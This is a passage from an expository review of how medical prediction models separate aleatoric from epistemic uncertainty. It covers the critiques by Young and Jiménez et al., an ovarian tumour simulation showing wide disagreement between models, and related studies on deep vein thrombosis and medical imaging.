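Hoarau and colleagues tried the procedure on hospital records from the MIMIC-IV database, with eight possible diseases. From basic facts such as age, weight and blood pressure, the model recognised 1% of the patients with alcoholic cirrhosis, and adding blood tests raised this to 59%. For *E. coli* infections, blood tests raised the share recognised only from 0% to 2%, but adding bacterial cultures raised it to 40%. Cultures didn't help the model recognise high blood pressure, where the share fell from 30% to 27%.

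These figures are shares of patients recognised, so they measure uncertainty only indirectly. The model also performed poorly. Its accuracy never got much above 50%, and Hoarau and colleagues had to lower their target from 95% to 50%. The most impressive gain came from a predictor that is nearly the diagnosis itself, since doctors diagnose *E. coli* infections largely by growing the bacteria in a culture.

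### The engineers' version

Hüllermeier and Waegeman note that Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, two structural engineers, share their view that the labels depend on context. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen's *Aleatory or epistemic?* (2009) calls an uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a possibility of reducing it, by gathering more data or refining the model, and aleatory if she does not. Two modellers with different plans or budgets can therefore label the same uncertainty differently without either being mistaken. Hüllermeier and Waegeman quote its statement that the terms are unambiguous only "within the confines of a model of analysis".

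Their paper's full title ends with the question "Does it matter?", and they answer yes. An engineer can use the labels to see which uncertainties she might reduce. More importantly, in their view, epistemic uncertainty can make random events dependent, and an engineer who mislabels it may overlook that dependence.

Suppose 100 women each have a 20% risk of cancer. If 20% is the true rate for such women, about 20 will have cancer, with a standard deviation of 4. Now suppose the true rate is either 5% or 35%, and nobody knows which. Each woman's risk is still 20%, but the hospital will probably see either about 5 cancers or about 35, and the standard deviation is 15. The difference matters a good deal to whoever books the operating theatres, but much less to a woman who has to decide today, because her own probability is 20% in both cases.

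Engineers still use the distinction, but Li, Valdebenito and colleagues (2026), in *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*, observe that the two kinds of uncertainty often coexist and interact. In their example, wind gusts are random, but engineers estimate how they vary from past records, so Li and colleagues regard models of aleatory uncertainty as themselves epistemic. A figure for a patient's aleatoric uncertainty is also an estimate and can be wrong.

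### Reliability in her particular case

Hüllermeier and Waegeman argue that an uncertainty estimate for each prediction is more useful in practice than a model's average accuracy. Their example is a patient who wants to know how reliable a test result is "in her particular case" rather than on average.

They make the difference precise by distinguishing marginal from conditional coverage. A model might give each patient a list of possible diagnoses, with a guarantee that 95% of the lists include the right one. Marginal coverage means that this holds on average over all patients. The lists could include the right diagnosis for 98% of 900 ordinary patients but only 68% of 100 unusual ones and still meet the guarantee (882 + 68 = 950 of 1,000). An unusual patient told "95%" would be badly misled. Conditional coverage means that the 95% holds for almost every combination of predictor values.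 Conformal prediction guarantees only marginal coverage, and Hoarau and colleagues warn that its coverage typically falls short for difficult cases.

Even conditional coverage describes everyone who shares the patient's predictor values, so her "particular case" is still a group and the reference class problem remains.

### The wrong kind of equation

A patient's estimated risk can also be wrong because the developers chose an unsuitable kind of model. Hüllermeier and Waegeman divide epistemic uncertainty into two parts. Estimation uncertainty, which they call approximation uncertainty, is about how far the fitted model is from the best model of its kind. Model uncertainty, in their sense, is about how far that best model is from the best possible predictor.

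Suppose the risk of death is high for patients with very low or very high blood potassium and lower for those in between. An equation in which risk can only rise or only fall with potassium cannot fit this pattern. As the training sample grows, estimation uncertainty shrinks towards zero, and the predictions of an ensemble of such equations converge on the wrong risk.

Hüllermeier and Waegeman say that model uncertainty is very difficult to capture, let alone quantify. Developers would have to consider every family of models they might have used and work out how likely each is to be the right one, which does not seem feasible. Most methods therefore assume that the chosen family contains a correct model. Hüllermeier and Waegeman accept that nobody can learn from data without some such assumption, but they say that researchers should not ignore the risk of choosing wrongly.

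Hüllermeier and Waegeman think that a very flexible model, such as a neural network, essentially removes model uncertainty, but that its estimation uncertainty tends to be high, especially when data are sparse. Strict assumptions, however, make uncertainty look smaller. In one of the survey's diagrams, a model classifies points by drawing a rectangle around one class. If the sides must be horizontal and vertical, all the rectangles that fit the data give the same classification for each of two new points. If tilted rectangles are also allowed, the rectangles that fit the same data give different classifications for both points. It follows, though the survey does not say so, that a doctor cannot tell from a low epistemic uncertainty alone whether it comes from many similar patients or just from a rigid equation.

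The criticism applies to Hüllermeier's earlier work with Senge and colleagues. Their method scores each model's fit relative to the best-fitting model's, so the best model always counts as fully plausible, however badly it fits. Hüllermeier and Waegeman suggest dropping this normalisation. If the best model then falls short of full plausibility, the shortfall would measure model uncertainty.

This also assumes that future patients resemble past ones. Hüllermeier and Waegeman compare a patient population that could change to a coin that someone may swap between tosses. If such a sudden change is possible, they say, assessing the uncertainty becomes difficult or even impossible. Waegeman later co-wrote a paper arguing that the usual estimates of epistemic uncertainty are incomplete.

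### "Irreducible" uncertainty in an allergy study

Shayakhmetova, Tasbolatuly and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian network-based risk stratification of allergic sensitization using NHANES population data*, cite Hüllermeier and Waegeman's survey for the definition of aleatoric uncertainty but don't mention that it depends on the setting. They used data on 8,285 participants in an American health survey to predict sensitisation, meaning that a person's blood contains IgE antibodies against a particular allergen. They counted participants as sensitised if at least one of 19 allergen-specific IgE tests reached a standard cut-off, and 47.1% met this criterion.

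The main version of the model predicts risk from the total amount of IgE in the blood and the percentage of eosinophils, a type of white blood cell. Each predictor has three levels, so the model can give only nine different risks. For people with a middle level of total IgE and a normal eosinophil percentage, the risk is 44.3%. Shayakhmetova and colleagues call the uncertainty behind this figure irreducible. They attribute it to biology, which they say "genuinely produces a mixture" of sensitised and non-sensitised people at these levels, rather than to a poorly specified model.

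They are right that more data of the same kind would not help, because the 44.3% figure is based on 2,210 people and its interval is already only about 42% to 46%. But their own model also includes asthma diagnosis, which changes the figure. Of the sensitised participants, 19.5% had an asthma diagnosis, compared with 9.3% of the others. In the model, asthma is related to the two blood measurements only through sensitisation, so Bayes' theorem can combine these percentages with the 44.3%. The risk of sensitisation becomes about 63% for someone with asthma and 41% for someone without it.

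The blood sample probably also holds more information. The middle level of total IgE covers 26.0 to 97.7 units, and people at both ends of that range get the same 44.3% risk. At the same eosinophil level, the risk is 13% just below the range and 79% just above it, so it very likely rises within the range too. If so, using the exact measurement would remove some of the "irreducible" uncertainty without any new test. Shayakhmetova and colleagues also improved the model's predictions slightly by adding age and sex.

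An allergen-specific IgE test would remove all of the uncertainty, because those measurements define the outcome. Shayakhmetova and colleagues concede that no other predictor in their network would fully resolve it "without moving to allergen-specific IgE measurements". In the same discussion, they say that when a risk is near 0.44, further testing or a symptom history could meaningfully shift the estimate, which is hard to reconcile with calling the uncertainty irreducible.

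The answer would be different if the model predicted allergic reactions. People can carry these antibodies without ever having a reaction, so allergen-specific IgE would be one more useful predictor and some uncertainty would remain. Shayakhmetova and colleagues say that their model does not predict clinical allergy and should not guide treatment until others have validated it.

Their example of epistemic uncertainty is the 36 people with low total IgE and a high eosinophil percentage, whose risk is 13.2%. They say that a larger dataset could move such people into a different risk category. This is unlikely, because the interval for 36 people runs from about 6% to 28%, and the low-risk category extends to 40%. A doctor relying on the labels would expect new information to help with these patients but not with those whose risk is 44.3%. For a patient in the 44.3% group, it would be more useful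 to tell the doctor that 44 in 100 people with the same two results are sensitised, and that an allergen-specific blood test would show whether the patient is one of them.

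## The case that the split cannot be defined or measured consistently

Hüllermeier and Waegeman advise researchers to state the setting before they call any uncertainty aleatoric or epistemic. Some critics think this is not enough. In *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy*, Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025) compare the definitions that machine learning researchers use and conclude that several popular ones contradict each other. Others have proved that the standard measure of epistemic uncertainty conflicts with its standard definition, or shown that common methods can wrongly attribute a model's own errors to chance. Some of these criticisms apply to the distinction itself, and others only to the methods for calculating the two uncertainties.

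### Conflicting definitions

Kirchhof and colleagues begin with a learner that has ruled out every model except two, one of which gives the outcome a probability of 0% and the other 100%. In a medical version, either every woman with a rare finding on an ovarian scan has cancer or none does, and the gynaecologist has no idea which. Many researchers define epistemic uncertainty by how much the plausible models disagree, which makes hers as high as it can be. Others define it by how many plausible models are left, which makes hers close to zero. Kirchhof and colleagues trace the counting definition to axioms by Wimmer and colleagues, a group that includes Hüllermeier. Still others measure how far a patient is from the training data, so their answer depends on how many similar women the training sample contains.

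Scoring epistemic uncertainty by how much the possible models disagree can rank patients in the opposite order from scoring it by how many models are possible. Mutual information, which measures disagreement, is 1 bit for the finding that means either certain cancer or certain health. If the gynaecologist instead thought every risk from 0% to 100% equally likely, it would be about 0.28 bits, as Alamri, Caprio and Brown calculate in *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026). Yet under Wimmer and colleagues' axioms, an equal spread over all risks is complete ignorance and should get the highest score. Mutual information seems closer to what a doctor needs. Learning which of the two models is right would cut the chance of a wrong diagnosis from 50% to zero. If every risk is equally likely, learning the true one would cut it only to 25% on average, as with the unknown coin.

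Researchers also disagree about how to classify the error of a model that is too simple, such as a straight line fitted to a risk that follows a curve. Some define aleatoric uncertainty as whatever the best model of the chosen kind cannot remove, so they count this error as aleatoric. Hüllermeier and Waegeman count it as epistemic, because developers could choose a richer kind of model. Many methods calculate epistemic uncertainty by subtracting aleatoric uncertainty from the total, so changing the definition of aleatoric uncertainty changes both numbers.

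Kirchhof and colleagues' last example is a chatbot that can ask follow-up questions. Such a chatbot might ask a patient about her chest pain. Her answers so far leave some uncertainty that more training would not remove, which suggests that it is aleatoric. But the chatbot could reduce it by asking another question, which suggests that it is epistemic. For the two blood markers, Hüllermeier and Waegeman could reply that adding a marker changes the setting. That reply is harder to use here, because the chatbot's input is always a text, and the patient's next answer only makes the text longer. One can still ask how much uncertainty remains given everything she has said so far, but that uncertainty is "irreducible" only in the sense that the next question has not been asked.

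Kirchhof and colleagues don't want to abolish the words. They suggest using them as rough labels and then explaining exactly what one means.

### More data or different data

Researchers often believe both that mutual information measures epistemic uncertainty and that epistemic uncertainty is the part of uncertainty that disappears as the training sample grows. In *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, Young (2026) proves that no way of classifying uncertainty can satisfy both beliefs.

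The proof uses an artificial world with two regions. All the training data come from region 0, where each outcome is a fair coin toss. The case to be predicted lies in region 1, where the outcomes are either all "yes" or all "no", with equal probability. A hidden fact determines which, and it has no effect in region 0.

The predicted probability in region 1 is therefore 50%, and the total uncertainty is 1 bit. Anyone who knew the hidden fact could predict the outcome with certainty, so the mutual information is also 1 bit and the aleatoric part is zero. Data from region 0 carry no information about the hidden fact, so the mutual information is still 1 bit after a million such cases. A single case from region 1 reduces it to zero.

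All of this uncertainty is therefore epistemic by the standard measure, but none of it is epistemic by the standard definition, because more training data would not reduce it. If there are only two categories, it must be aleatoric, yet the measured aleatoric part is zero. So either some aleatoric uncertainty disappears after one observation, or some epistemic uncertainty cannot be reduced by any amount of training data.

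The regions could be two hospitals, for example. Developers train a model on scans from hospital A to find tumours. Hospital B has a different scanner, whose images sometimes show a faint shadow that never appears at hospital A. The shadow is either always a tumour or always a fault of the scanner, and nobody knows which. A doctor at hospital B gives the model a scan with the shadow. Another million scans from hospital A would not show whether it is a tumour, but one biopsy result from an earlier patient with the same shadow would.

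Medical findings are seldom this clear-cut, and Young also covers the case in which the hidden fact makes an outcome likely but not certain. Suppose the shadow means a risk of either 10% or 90%. The epistemic part is then 0.531 bits, the same as for an ensemble in which half the models predict 10% and half predict 90%. Scans from hospital A never reduce it, but biopsying one patient with the shadow would reduce it to 0.21 bits, and biopsying two would reduce it to 0.12 bits on average.

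The contradiction depends on region 1 being absent from the training data. If even a tiny share comes from there, the epistemic part shrinks towards zero as the sample grows, which the standard definition requires, though it may shrink very slowly. If one patient in 10,000 has the shadow, a training sample of 1,000 has a 90% chance of including nobody with it, so the theorem is close to true in practice for rare groups.

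Young proposes three categories to replace the usual two. Aleatoric uncertainty would remain even if one knew the hidden fact. *Sample-reducible* epistemic uncertainty would disappear with more data of the same kind, and *mechanism-reducible* epistemic uncertainty would disappear only with data from somewhere else. A single number for epistemic uncertainty does not show whether developers should collect more data or different data. The doctor at hospital B could use the three-way version immediately, because knowing that the model had never been trained on a scan with this shadow would give her a reason to ignore its prediction and order a biopsy.

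More data of the same kind can even increase the epistemic part slightly. In another of Young's constructions, it rose from about 0.017 to 0.021 bits when the training sample grew from 2 points to 32.

A test can also create epistemic uncertainty. In a medical version of Young's example, half of all test strips turn blue if the patient has a disease, and the other half turn blue if she does not. The strips look identical, and her risk is 50%. Before the test, knowing which kind of strip it is would not help the doctor diagnose her. After the strip turns blue, knowing which kind it is would tell the doctor whether she has the disease. Her risk is still 50%, but all of the uncertainty has become epistemic.

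### Where uncertainty comes from and what would reduce it

The idea behind these theorems predates Young's work, and Young does not claim to have discovered it. In a 2023 survey of language generation, Baan and colleagues observed that where an uncertainty comes from and whether it can be reduced are separate questions.

The source of uncertainty does not reliably show whether it can be reduced, though people often assume that nothing can be done about chance and that more data will fix ignorance. With blood marker A alone, a patient's diagnosis is a matter of chance, but measuring marker B removes the uncertainty. More scans from hospital A do not help with interpreting the shadow at hospital B, even though that uncertainty comes from ignorance. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (Gruber, Schenk and colleagues, 2023) makes the related point that reducibility depends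 heavily on what one counts as knowledge.

Authors disagree about whether the aleatoric–epistemic split classifies uncertainty by its source or by whether it can be reduced. Physicists have long divided uncertainty into statistical and systematic. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) treats that division as a classification by source and the aleatoric–epistemic split as a classification by nature, or reducibility. It warns against equating "statistical" with "aleatoric" or "systematic" with "epistemic". Many other authors, including most who write about medical prediction, use "aleatoric" and "epistemic" to name sources. A doctor who reads that the uncertainty in a patient's prediction is epistemic may therefore not know whether someone has traced it to a lack of knowledge or has checked that more information would remove it.

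### When the models in an ensemble agree

The measure would conflict with the definition even if developers could calculate mutual information exactly. In practice, they often estimate it from the disagreement among models in an ensemble. Young proves two further theorems, which suggest that this disagreement can depend more on how developers train the models than on what remains uncertain given the data.

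One theorem concerns networks that learn from many simulated problems. Suppose the shadow means a 90% risk in half of the problems and a 10% risk in the other half. In an ideal ensemble, half of the networks would predict 90% and half 10%, and their disagreement would correctly show 0.531 bits of epistemic uncertainty. But training penalises each network for its errors across all the problems, so the best single prediction is 50%. Better training therefore brings every network closer to 50% and reduces their disagreement.

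Young tested this with ensembles of eight small networks. During training, the ensembles' estimate of epistemic uncertainty fell from 0.33 bits to 0.0005, while the true value stayed at 0.531. Anyone who applied the entropy formula to the trained networks would conclude that the uncertainty was entirely aleatoric, as it is for a fair coin.

The other theorem concerns models with more adjustable weights than training points. Many combinations of weights then fit the data perfectly. Training starts from random weights and changes them only as much as needed to fit the data, so some of the initial randomness remains in the predictions. For the simple linear models that Young analyses, doubling the spread of the starting weights quadruples the variance between the models' predictions. In an experiment with 256 models, each with 60 weights and trained on 20 points, the theorem's formula for this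 variance matched the measured value with a typical error of 1.9%. Developers could therefore obtain almost any amount of "epistemic uncertainty" by changing the spread of the starting weights, which has nothing to do with the patients.

Real ensembles probably lie between these two extremes, as Young says, and neither experiment used medical data. But the theorems may explain why Meijerink and colleagues' ensembles did so poorly at flagging intensive care patients from groups missing from the training data. The models in an ensemble may well make similar predictions for such patients if nothing in the data forces their predictions to differ.

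Young adds that a model with this problem would pass every calibration test. This is true on average over the possible values of the hidden fact, and for any test at hospital A. But a test on patients with the shadow at hospital B would quickly reveal the problem, because far more or far fewer than half of them would have tumours. This is a good reason to check a model's predictions at each hospital that plans to use it.

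### When a model's errors look like chance

Waegeman himself co-wrote one of the most serious criticisms. *Position: Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete* (Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman, 2025), a paper for the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, argues that the usual methods miss a model's systematic errors and count them as aleatoric uncertainty.

The argument is easiest to follow for an outcome that is a number, such as blood pressure. Developers often train a network to give both a prediction and an estimate of the noise, meaning how much patients vary around the prediction. The network learns the noise from the gaps between its predictions and the observed values. It has no way to separate gaps that arise because patients vary from gaps that arise because the prediction is wrong. Measured as variances, the result is

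expected noise estimate = true noise + (systematic error of the prediction)²

Suppose that patients with kidney disease have an average blood pressure of 120 after taking a certain drug, with a standard deviation of 5, and that a model predicts 132 for them. The true variance is 25, and the error of 12 adds its square, 144, so the model's noise estimate is 169, or a standard deviation of 13. If every network in an ensemble makes the same error, their predictions agree and the estimate of epistemic uncertainty is close to zero.

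The patients in this example respond quite predictably to the drug, and the model is wrong about them. But a doctor would see a prediction of 132 with high aleatoric and low epistemic uncertainty. She would probably conclude that patients like hers respond unpredictably and that nobody could predict their responses better. She might then raise the dose for a patient who doesn't need it. A model designed to abstain when epistemic uncertainty is high, as Bakumenko and colleagues recommend, would not abstain here.

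Jiménez and colleagues showed the failure with artificial data, for which they knew the right answers. The outcome followed a curve that swung up and down rapidly on the left and was smooth on the right. They added almost no noise on the left and a lot on the right. A correct method should therefore find low aleatoric and high epistemic uncertainty on the left, and the reverse on the right.

An ensemble of networks failed to follow the swings on the left side, so its noise estimate there was much too high. The networks also made similar mistakes, so the epistemic estimate was too low. Jiménez and colleagues blame regularisation, techniques that keep networks from fitting every irregularity in a small sample and therefore tend to smooth out real swings as well. Increasing the training sample from 50 to 500 points reduced the epistemic estimate even though the predictions were still wrong,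 and the noise estimate on the left remained too high.

The epistemic estimate also leaves out part of the variance. The networks in a standard ensemble all learn from the same data, so their disagreement reflects the randomness of training but not how the predictions would change with a different sample of patients. To measure both sources of variance, Jiménez and colleagues generated 20 separate datasets and trained ten networks on each. With 100 points in each dataset, the variance across all 200 networks was 0.041, while the standard ensemble method gave 0.007. Training each network on a random part of the data should have brought the estimate closer to the full variance, but it gave 0.006.

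Of the eight methods that Jiménez and colleagues compared, not all gave too low a figure. Three gave values above 0.041, and two of these were more than 50 times as high. Jiménez and colleagues attribute the high values to a failure to learn the curve, not to better estimates of the variance. A spread this wide is troubling in itself, because all eight methods are meant to measure the same thing.

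They also used records of more than a million New York taxi trips, with trip length as the outcome. The ensemble again underestimated the variance for most trips, and its estimates agreed well with the part that comes from the training procedure. Its average noise estimate was very close to the reference value (0.1222 against 0.1218), but the estimate was worse for trips with badly wrong predictions. The reference value came from five networks trained on all the data, so it may also contain systematic errors. The taxi results support the criticism of the epistemic estimate more strongly than the claim that errors inflate the aleatoric one.

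Most medical predictions discussed so far concern yes-or-no outcomes. For these, the aleatoric variance is p(1 − p), which depends only on the predicted risk, p. If a model predicts a 20% risk, its aleatoric estimate is 0.16. The correct value is 0.0475 if the true risk is 5%, and 0.25 if the true risk is 50%. A systematic error can therefore make an outcome look either more or less random than it is.

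There is still some evidence that the error usually goes in the direction Jiménez and colleagues describe. Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues (2026) state in *JUCAL* that over-regularised ensembles usually overestimate aleatoric uncertainty and underestimate epistemic uncertainty in classification. Alamri and colleagues found something similar in an artificial yes-or-no problem with 20,000 training examples. Networks with only one or two internal units were more uncertain than the true probabilities justified. More data would not have removed the excess, so the standard definitions would make it aleatoric, but larger networks did remove it. With only 200 examples, the large networks became overconfident, so a bigger model is not a general remedy.

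When errors could be dangerous, Jiménez and colleagues recommend that developers compare several methods and look for systematic error separately, with new data or expert knowledge. They also recommend treating an estimate of epistemic uncertainty as a lower bound on how much uncertainty further knowledge could remove. That last recommendation looks too optimistic, because three of their eight methods gave more variance than the reference, and Young's theorem on starting weights shows that disagreement can exceed the true epistemic uncertainty by any factor.

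### What the defenders reply

According to Alamri and colleagues, Sale and colleagues argued in 2026 that the distinction's alleged failures "are better understood as flaws of particular mathematical frameworks". Like Hüllermeier and Waegeman, Sale and colleagues define the labels relative to a stated set-up, so the same uncertainty can be aleatoric in one set-up and epistemic in another without contradiction.

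This is a good answer to several of Kirchhof and colleagues' examples. The error from fitting a straight line is aleatoric if developers must use a straight line and epistemic if they may use a curve. It also partly answers Young. Hüllermeier and Waegeman's setting includes the population that patients come from, and the patient with the shadow comes from a different population. If the setting allows data from hospital B, the uncertainty about her is reducible.

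Young foresees this reply and says that anyone who makes it concedes the main point. Once "reducible" means reducible by some data or other, one has to specify which data, as in the three-way division. Young accepts that few researchers would defend the strict definition if asked, but argues that their systems still rely on it. For example, some systems respond to high epistemic uncertainty by requesting more data from the same source. Researchers also often test a new measure of epistemic uncertainty by checking that it falls as the training sample grows, as Senge and colleagues did with the chest pain patients.

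The contradiction disappears if one defines epistemic uncertainty as whatever comes from not knowing the true outcome probabilities, whether or not it can be reduced. The true risk for patients with the shadow is either 0% or 100%, and nobody knows which, so all of the uncertainty is epistemic. The systematic error in the blood pressure model is epistemic too, because the model's user does not know the true distribution. But calling uncertainty "epistemic" then no longer implies that data from more patients would reduce it, which was one of the main practical reasons for using the term.

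Young's central theorem therefore rules out a popular definition of epistemic uncertainty but leaves the concept usable. The results on ensembles and systematic error concern only the estimates. The distinction between the concept and its estimates matters to theorists but is of little help to a doctor, because she sees only an estimate.

Mucsányi and colleagues, cited by Kirchhof and colleagues, tested twelve methods that give separate aleatoric and epistemic estimates. The two estimates were strongly correlated in every method, with rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999. The aleatoric estimates were also about as good as the epistemic ones at detecting inputs unlike the training data, which is supposed to be a task for epistemic estimates. Part of the correlation may come from the arithmetic used to calculate the estimates, as in Yang and colleagues' radiotherapy study, but a doctor who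 receives two strongly correlated estimates still learns little more from both than from either one.

In 2026, Heiss and colleagues found that estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty can respond differently to more training data. They adjusted an ensemble with two constants, one for how confident each model is and one for how much the models disagree, and chose the values that gave the best predictions on a set of cases with known answers. For six collections of texts, they compared ensembles trained on a tenth of the data with ensembles trained on all of it. In ensembles of 50 models, the epistemic estimate was substantially lower with all the data in all six collections, but the aleatoric estimate did not consistently fall.

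That is how the estimates should behave, and it counts against the view that nobody can ever separate them. But Young criticises this kind of test. It shows that the estimate responds to more data of the same kind, but it cannot reveal uncertainty that only different data would remove. In Jiménez and colleagues' experiment, the epistemic estimate fell as the sample grew, even where the predictions were badly wrong.

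*Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic–Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (Mukherjee, Bailleux and colleagues, 2026) separates the two estimates by taking them from different parts of the model. Epistemic uncertainty is the disagreement among several sub-models. A dedicated component, trained on how often human readers disagreed about a text, estimates aleatoric uncertainty. On a collection of restaurant reviews, one version's aleatoric estimate correlated at 0.74 with the readers' disagreement, and its epistemic estimate correlated at 0.25 with the model's mistakes.

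The higher correlation is less impressive because Mukherjee and colleagues trained that component to predict disagreement, so the separation is partly built in. Developers could copy the method in medicine when several radiologists have read each scan, but they would be measuring how hard a scan is to read. Radiologists may all agree that a tumour looks benign and all be wrong, and they may disagree about a scan that a better-trained colleague would find easy. In both cases, the level of agreement reveals little about how predictable the patient's outcome is.

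Hüllermeier and Waegeman have themselves become more cautious about tests of epistemic uncertainty. In *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026), they and their co-authors define the target of epistemic uncertainty as regret, the extra error a model makes compared with the best possible predictor. This definition does not mention reducibility either. They compared standard methods on data labelled by several people, and some methods ranked first on one task but last on another. They conclude that researchers must state which decision an estimate is meant to support.

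Even a consistent definition may leave some uncertainty without an obvious category. Bickford Smith, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, argue that the split cannot express all the quantities that interest researchers. Heiss and colleagues use the split throughout, but acknowledge that some aspects of data collection and some methods for filling in missing values do not always fit either category. Suppose a nurse forgets to enter a woman's CA125 level and the software fills in the average for women of her age. Her predicted risk is now uncertain because the model does not have her real result. That result may be in the laboratory's files, but her gynaecologist could not learn this from either label.

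## The case for a longer list of sources

A missing CA125 result does have a place in the classification that Barreñada and colleagues propose. Like many clinical statisticians, they think that sorting uncertainty by its source makes sense but that two categories are too few. They keep aleatoric uncertainty as it is and divide epistemic uncertainty into estimation, model and applicability uncertainty, because these three have different remedies.

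Estimation uncertainty comes from having a finite training sample. If developers fitted the same kind of model to two samples of 400 women from the same hospital, the two equations would give a new patient somewhat different risks. Model uncertainty, as Barreñada and colleagues use the term, comes from not knowing which type of equation to use, which predictors to include or how best to tune the software. Applicability uncertainty comes from using the model in a particular place, and it has two parts. Data uncertainty arises because hospitals define and measure things differently and have different gaps in their records, so the missing CA125 result belongs here. Population uncertainty arises because patients and their care differ between hospitals and change over time.

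The researchers' own knowledge and habits affect all of these. Some teams prefer regression and others deep learning, and many do things that statisticians advise against, such as reducing a continuous measurement to "high" or "low", or discarding every patient with an incomplete record. Riley and colleagues cite a review that found 545 of 606 prognostic models for Covid-19 at high risk of bias. In *The Enemies of Reliable and Useful Clinical Prediction Models*, Van Calster, van Smeden and colleagues complain that researchers develop many models with poor methods and never evaluate them.

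### The ovarian tumour experiment

To find out how much each source matters, Barreñada and colleagues took the records of 1,122 women who had surgery for an ovarian tumour in Leuven, Belgium, between 1999 and 2015. They set aside 100 of these women as test patients. They then used software that imitates the patterns in real data to generate 100,000 synthetic patients per hospital from the remaining records and those of about 2,200 women in Rome and Malmö. Their preferred model was a logistic regression with six predictors: age, CA125, the tumour's largest diameter, its proportion of solid tissue, whether both ovaries had tumours, and whether the tumour had small internal growths with blood flow.

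They then varied the procedure. They specified the model in 33 ways, using 27 logistic regressions and six methods that combine many decision trees. They prepared the data in six ways, using two definitions of tumour size and three treatments of missing CA125 values. They took the training patients from each of the three hospitals in turn, which made 33 × 6 × 3 = 594 scenarios. For each scenario they drew 100 random training samples, which gave 59,400 models and as many estimated risks for each of the 100 women. They repeated this with training samples of 400, 2,000 and 10,000 patients.

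Barreñada and colleagues summarise the results for each woman with two numbers. The 95% range is the width, in percentage points, of the middle 95% of her estimated risks. Decision uncertainty, which can range from 0 to 50%, is the share of models that differ from the majority on whether her risk reaches 10%, the usual threshold for referral. The table gives averages over the 100 women. The rows for training sample, data preparation and hospital come from the preferred logistic regression.

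| What varied | 95% range, 400 patients | 95% range, 10,000 patients | Decision uncertainty, 400 patients | Decision uncertainty, 10,000 patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training sample only | 22 points | 4 points | 6% | 1% |
| Modelling choices only | 22 points | 18 points | 6% | 5% |
| Data preparation only | 11 points | 9 points | 5% | 4% |
| Hospital only | 15 points | 11 points | 8% | 8% |
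| Everything | 46 points | 39 points | 12% | 11% |

More data nearly eliminated estimation uncertainty but had little effect on uncertainty from other sources. Even with 10,000 training patients, one woman's estimated risks covered almost the whole range from 0 to 100%.

The models' discrimination, the chance that a model ranks a woman with cancer above one without, averaged 92 to 93% both when only the training sample varied and when everything did. A developer who reported only this usual measure of performance would have no reason to suspect that an equally good model might give the same woman a very different risk.

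The choice of hospital changed more decisions than any other single source. With only three hospitals, a woman's decision uncertainty is either zero or one third, so an average of 8% means one hospital's model led to a different decision from the other two for about a quarter of the women. This is probably because 50% of the tumours in Rome were malignant, compared with 37% in Leuven and 23% in Malmö, so a model trained in Rome will tend to predict higher risks. Updating the model with local data could correct much of this difference.

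### How far to trust the 39 points

The synthetic patients are one reason for caution. The software imitates about a thousand real women per hospital, so generating more records cannot add new facts about ovarian tumours. When Barreñada and colleagues repeated the analysis with real patients and samples of 400, the training sample alone and the modelling choices alone each gave an average range of 22 points, the same as with synthetic patients. The results for small samples are therefore fairly secure. The finding that more data hardly helps depends on the simulation, but it is plausible because a larger sample from Rome would not make Rome's patients more like Malmö's.

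The 39 points also depend on which scenarios Barreñada and colleagues chose, and they had no protocol fixed in advance. They think they probably underestimated the uncertainty, because they never varied the six predictors and tried only a few versions of the tree-based methods.

Some of their other choices have the opposite effect. In several scenarios they split continuous measurements at the median, which is close to a practice they criticise. Some of the models were also bad. With 10,000 training patients, the median model achieved 18% of the improvement that a perfect model would bring over referring everyone, and the worst did much more harm than referring everyone. A competent team would discard models that harmful, but they still count towards the range.

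One way of handling missing CA125 values, filling each gap with the median for women with the same diagnosis, is particularly doubtful. No clinic could do this for a new patient, because her diagnosis is what the model has to predict. Gruber and colleagues, in *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning*, warn that using the outcome to fill in predictors often leaks the answer into the prediction. If Barreñada and colleagues also did this for the 26 test patients without a CA125 result, it would explain why, when only the data preparation varied, the widest range of predictions that random forests (one of the tree-based methods) gave any woman rose from 63 to 93 points as the training sample grew. More data should not normally widen the range, but here it would help a random forest learn which filled-in value means cancer.

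The 39 points measure the spread across a set of models that one team put together, and another team's set would give a different number. They are not an interval with a 95% chance of containing a woman's true risk.

### The same problem in other diseases

The general finding does not depend on this dataset. Yusufujiang, Andaur Navarro and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction models developed using artificial intelligence*, built five types of model to diagnose deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot in the leg, from the same six predictors in 6,087 patients. Three of the models had the same discrimination, 84%, but gave one patient risks of 1.1%, 1.2% and 2.8%, which fall on both sides of the 2% threshold for further investigation. The other two models, with discrimination of 81% and 82%, gave the same patient risks of 0% and 10%.

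At that threshold, the three models with equal discrimination would lead to very different care. Plain logistic regression flagged 98% of the patients with a clot and cleared 31% of those without. The neural network flagged 82% and cleared 75%. Ridge regression, a version of logistic regression that makes predictions less extreme, estimated every patient's risk at above 2%, so it cleared nobody.

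Some of the disagreement between the models comes from ordinary miscalibration. Yusufujiang and colleagues say the two weaker models are miscalibrated, and the neural network seems to be too, although they judge its calibration good. About 5% of the patients it cleared had a clot, which is too many if their risks were really below 2%. A developer can detect and correct an error like that, so not all disagreement between models reflects a lasting lack of knowledge.

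Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, varied much less. They trained 1,000 neural networks on five kinds of medical image, in groups of 50. The networks in each group had the same data and design, and differed only in the random starting weights of their last layer. Only two of the 1,000 were statistically distinguishable from the best in their group. Yet the share of images on which the 50 networks did not all agree ranged from 1.2% for one design on blood cells to 50% for another on breast ultrasound.

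Those figures need some care, because an image counts as unstable if even one network disagrees. Networks can also be "indistinguishable" because the test was too small. In one breast ultrasound group, accuracy differed by up to 16%, but the test still could not separate the networks. In another experiment, larger networks gave more stable predictions when they were also more accurate, as with breast ultrasound, but network size made almost no difference for X-rays. Agreement does not guarantee a correct diagnosis, since all 50 networks gave the same wrong diagnosis for some images.

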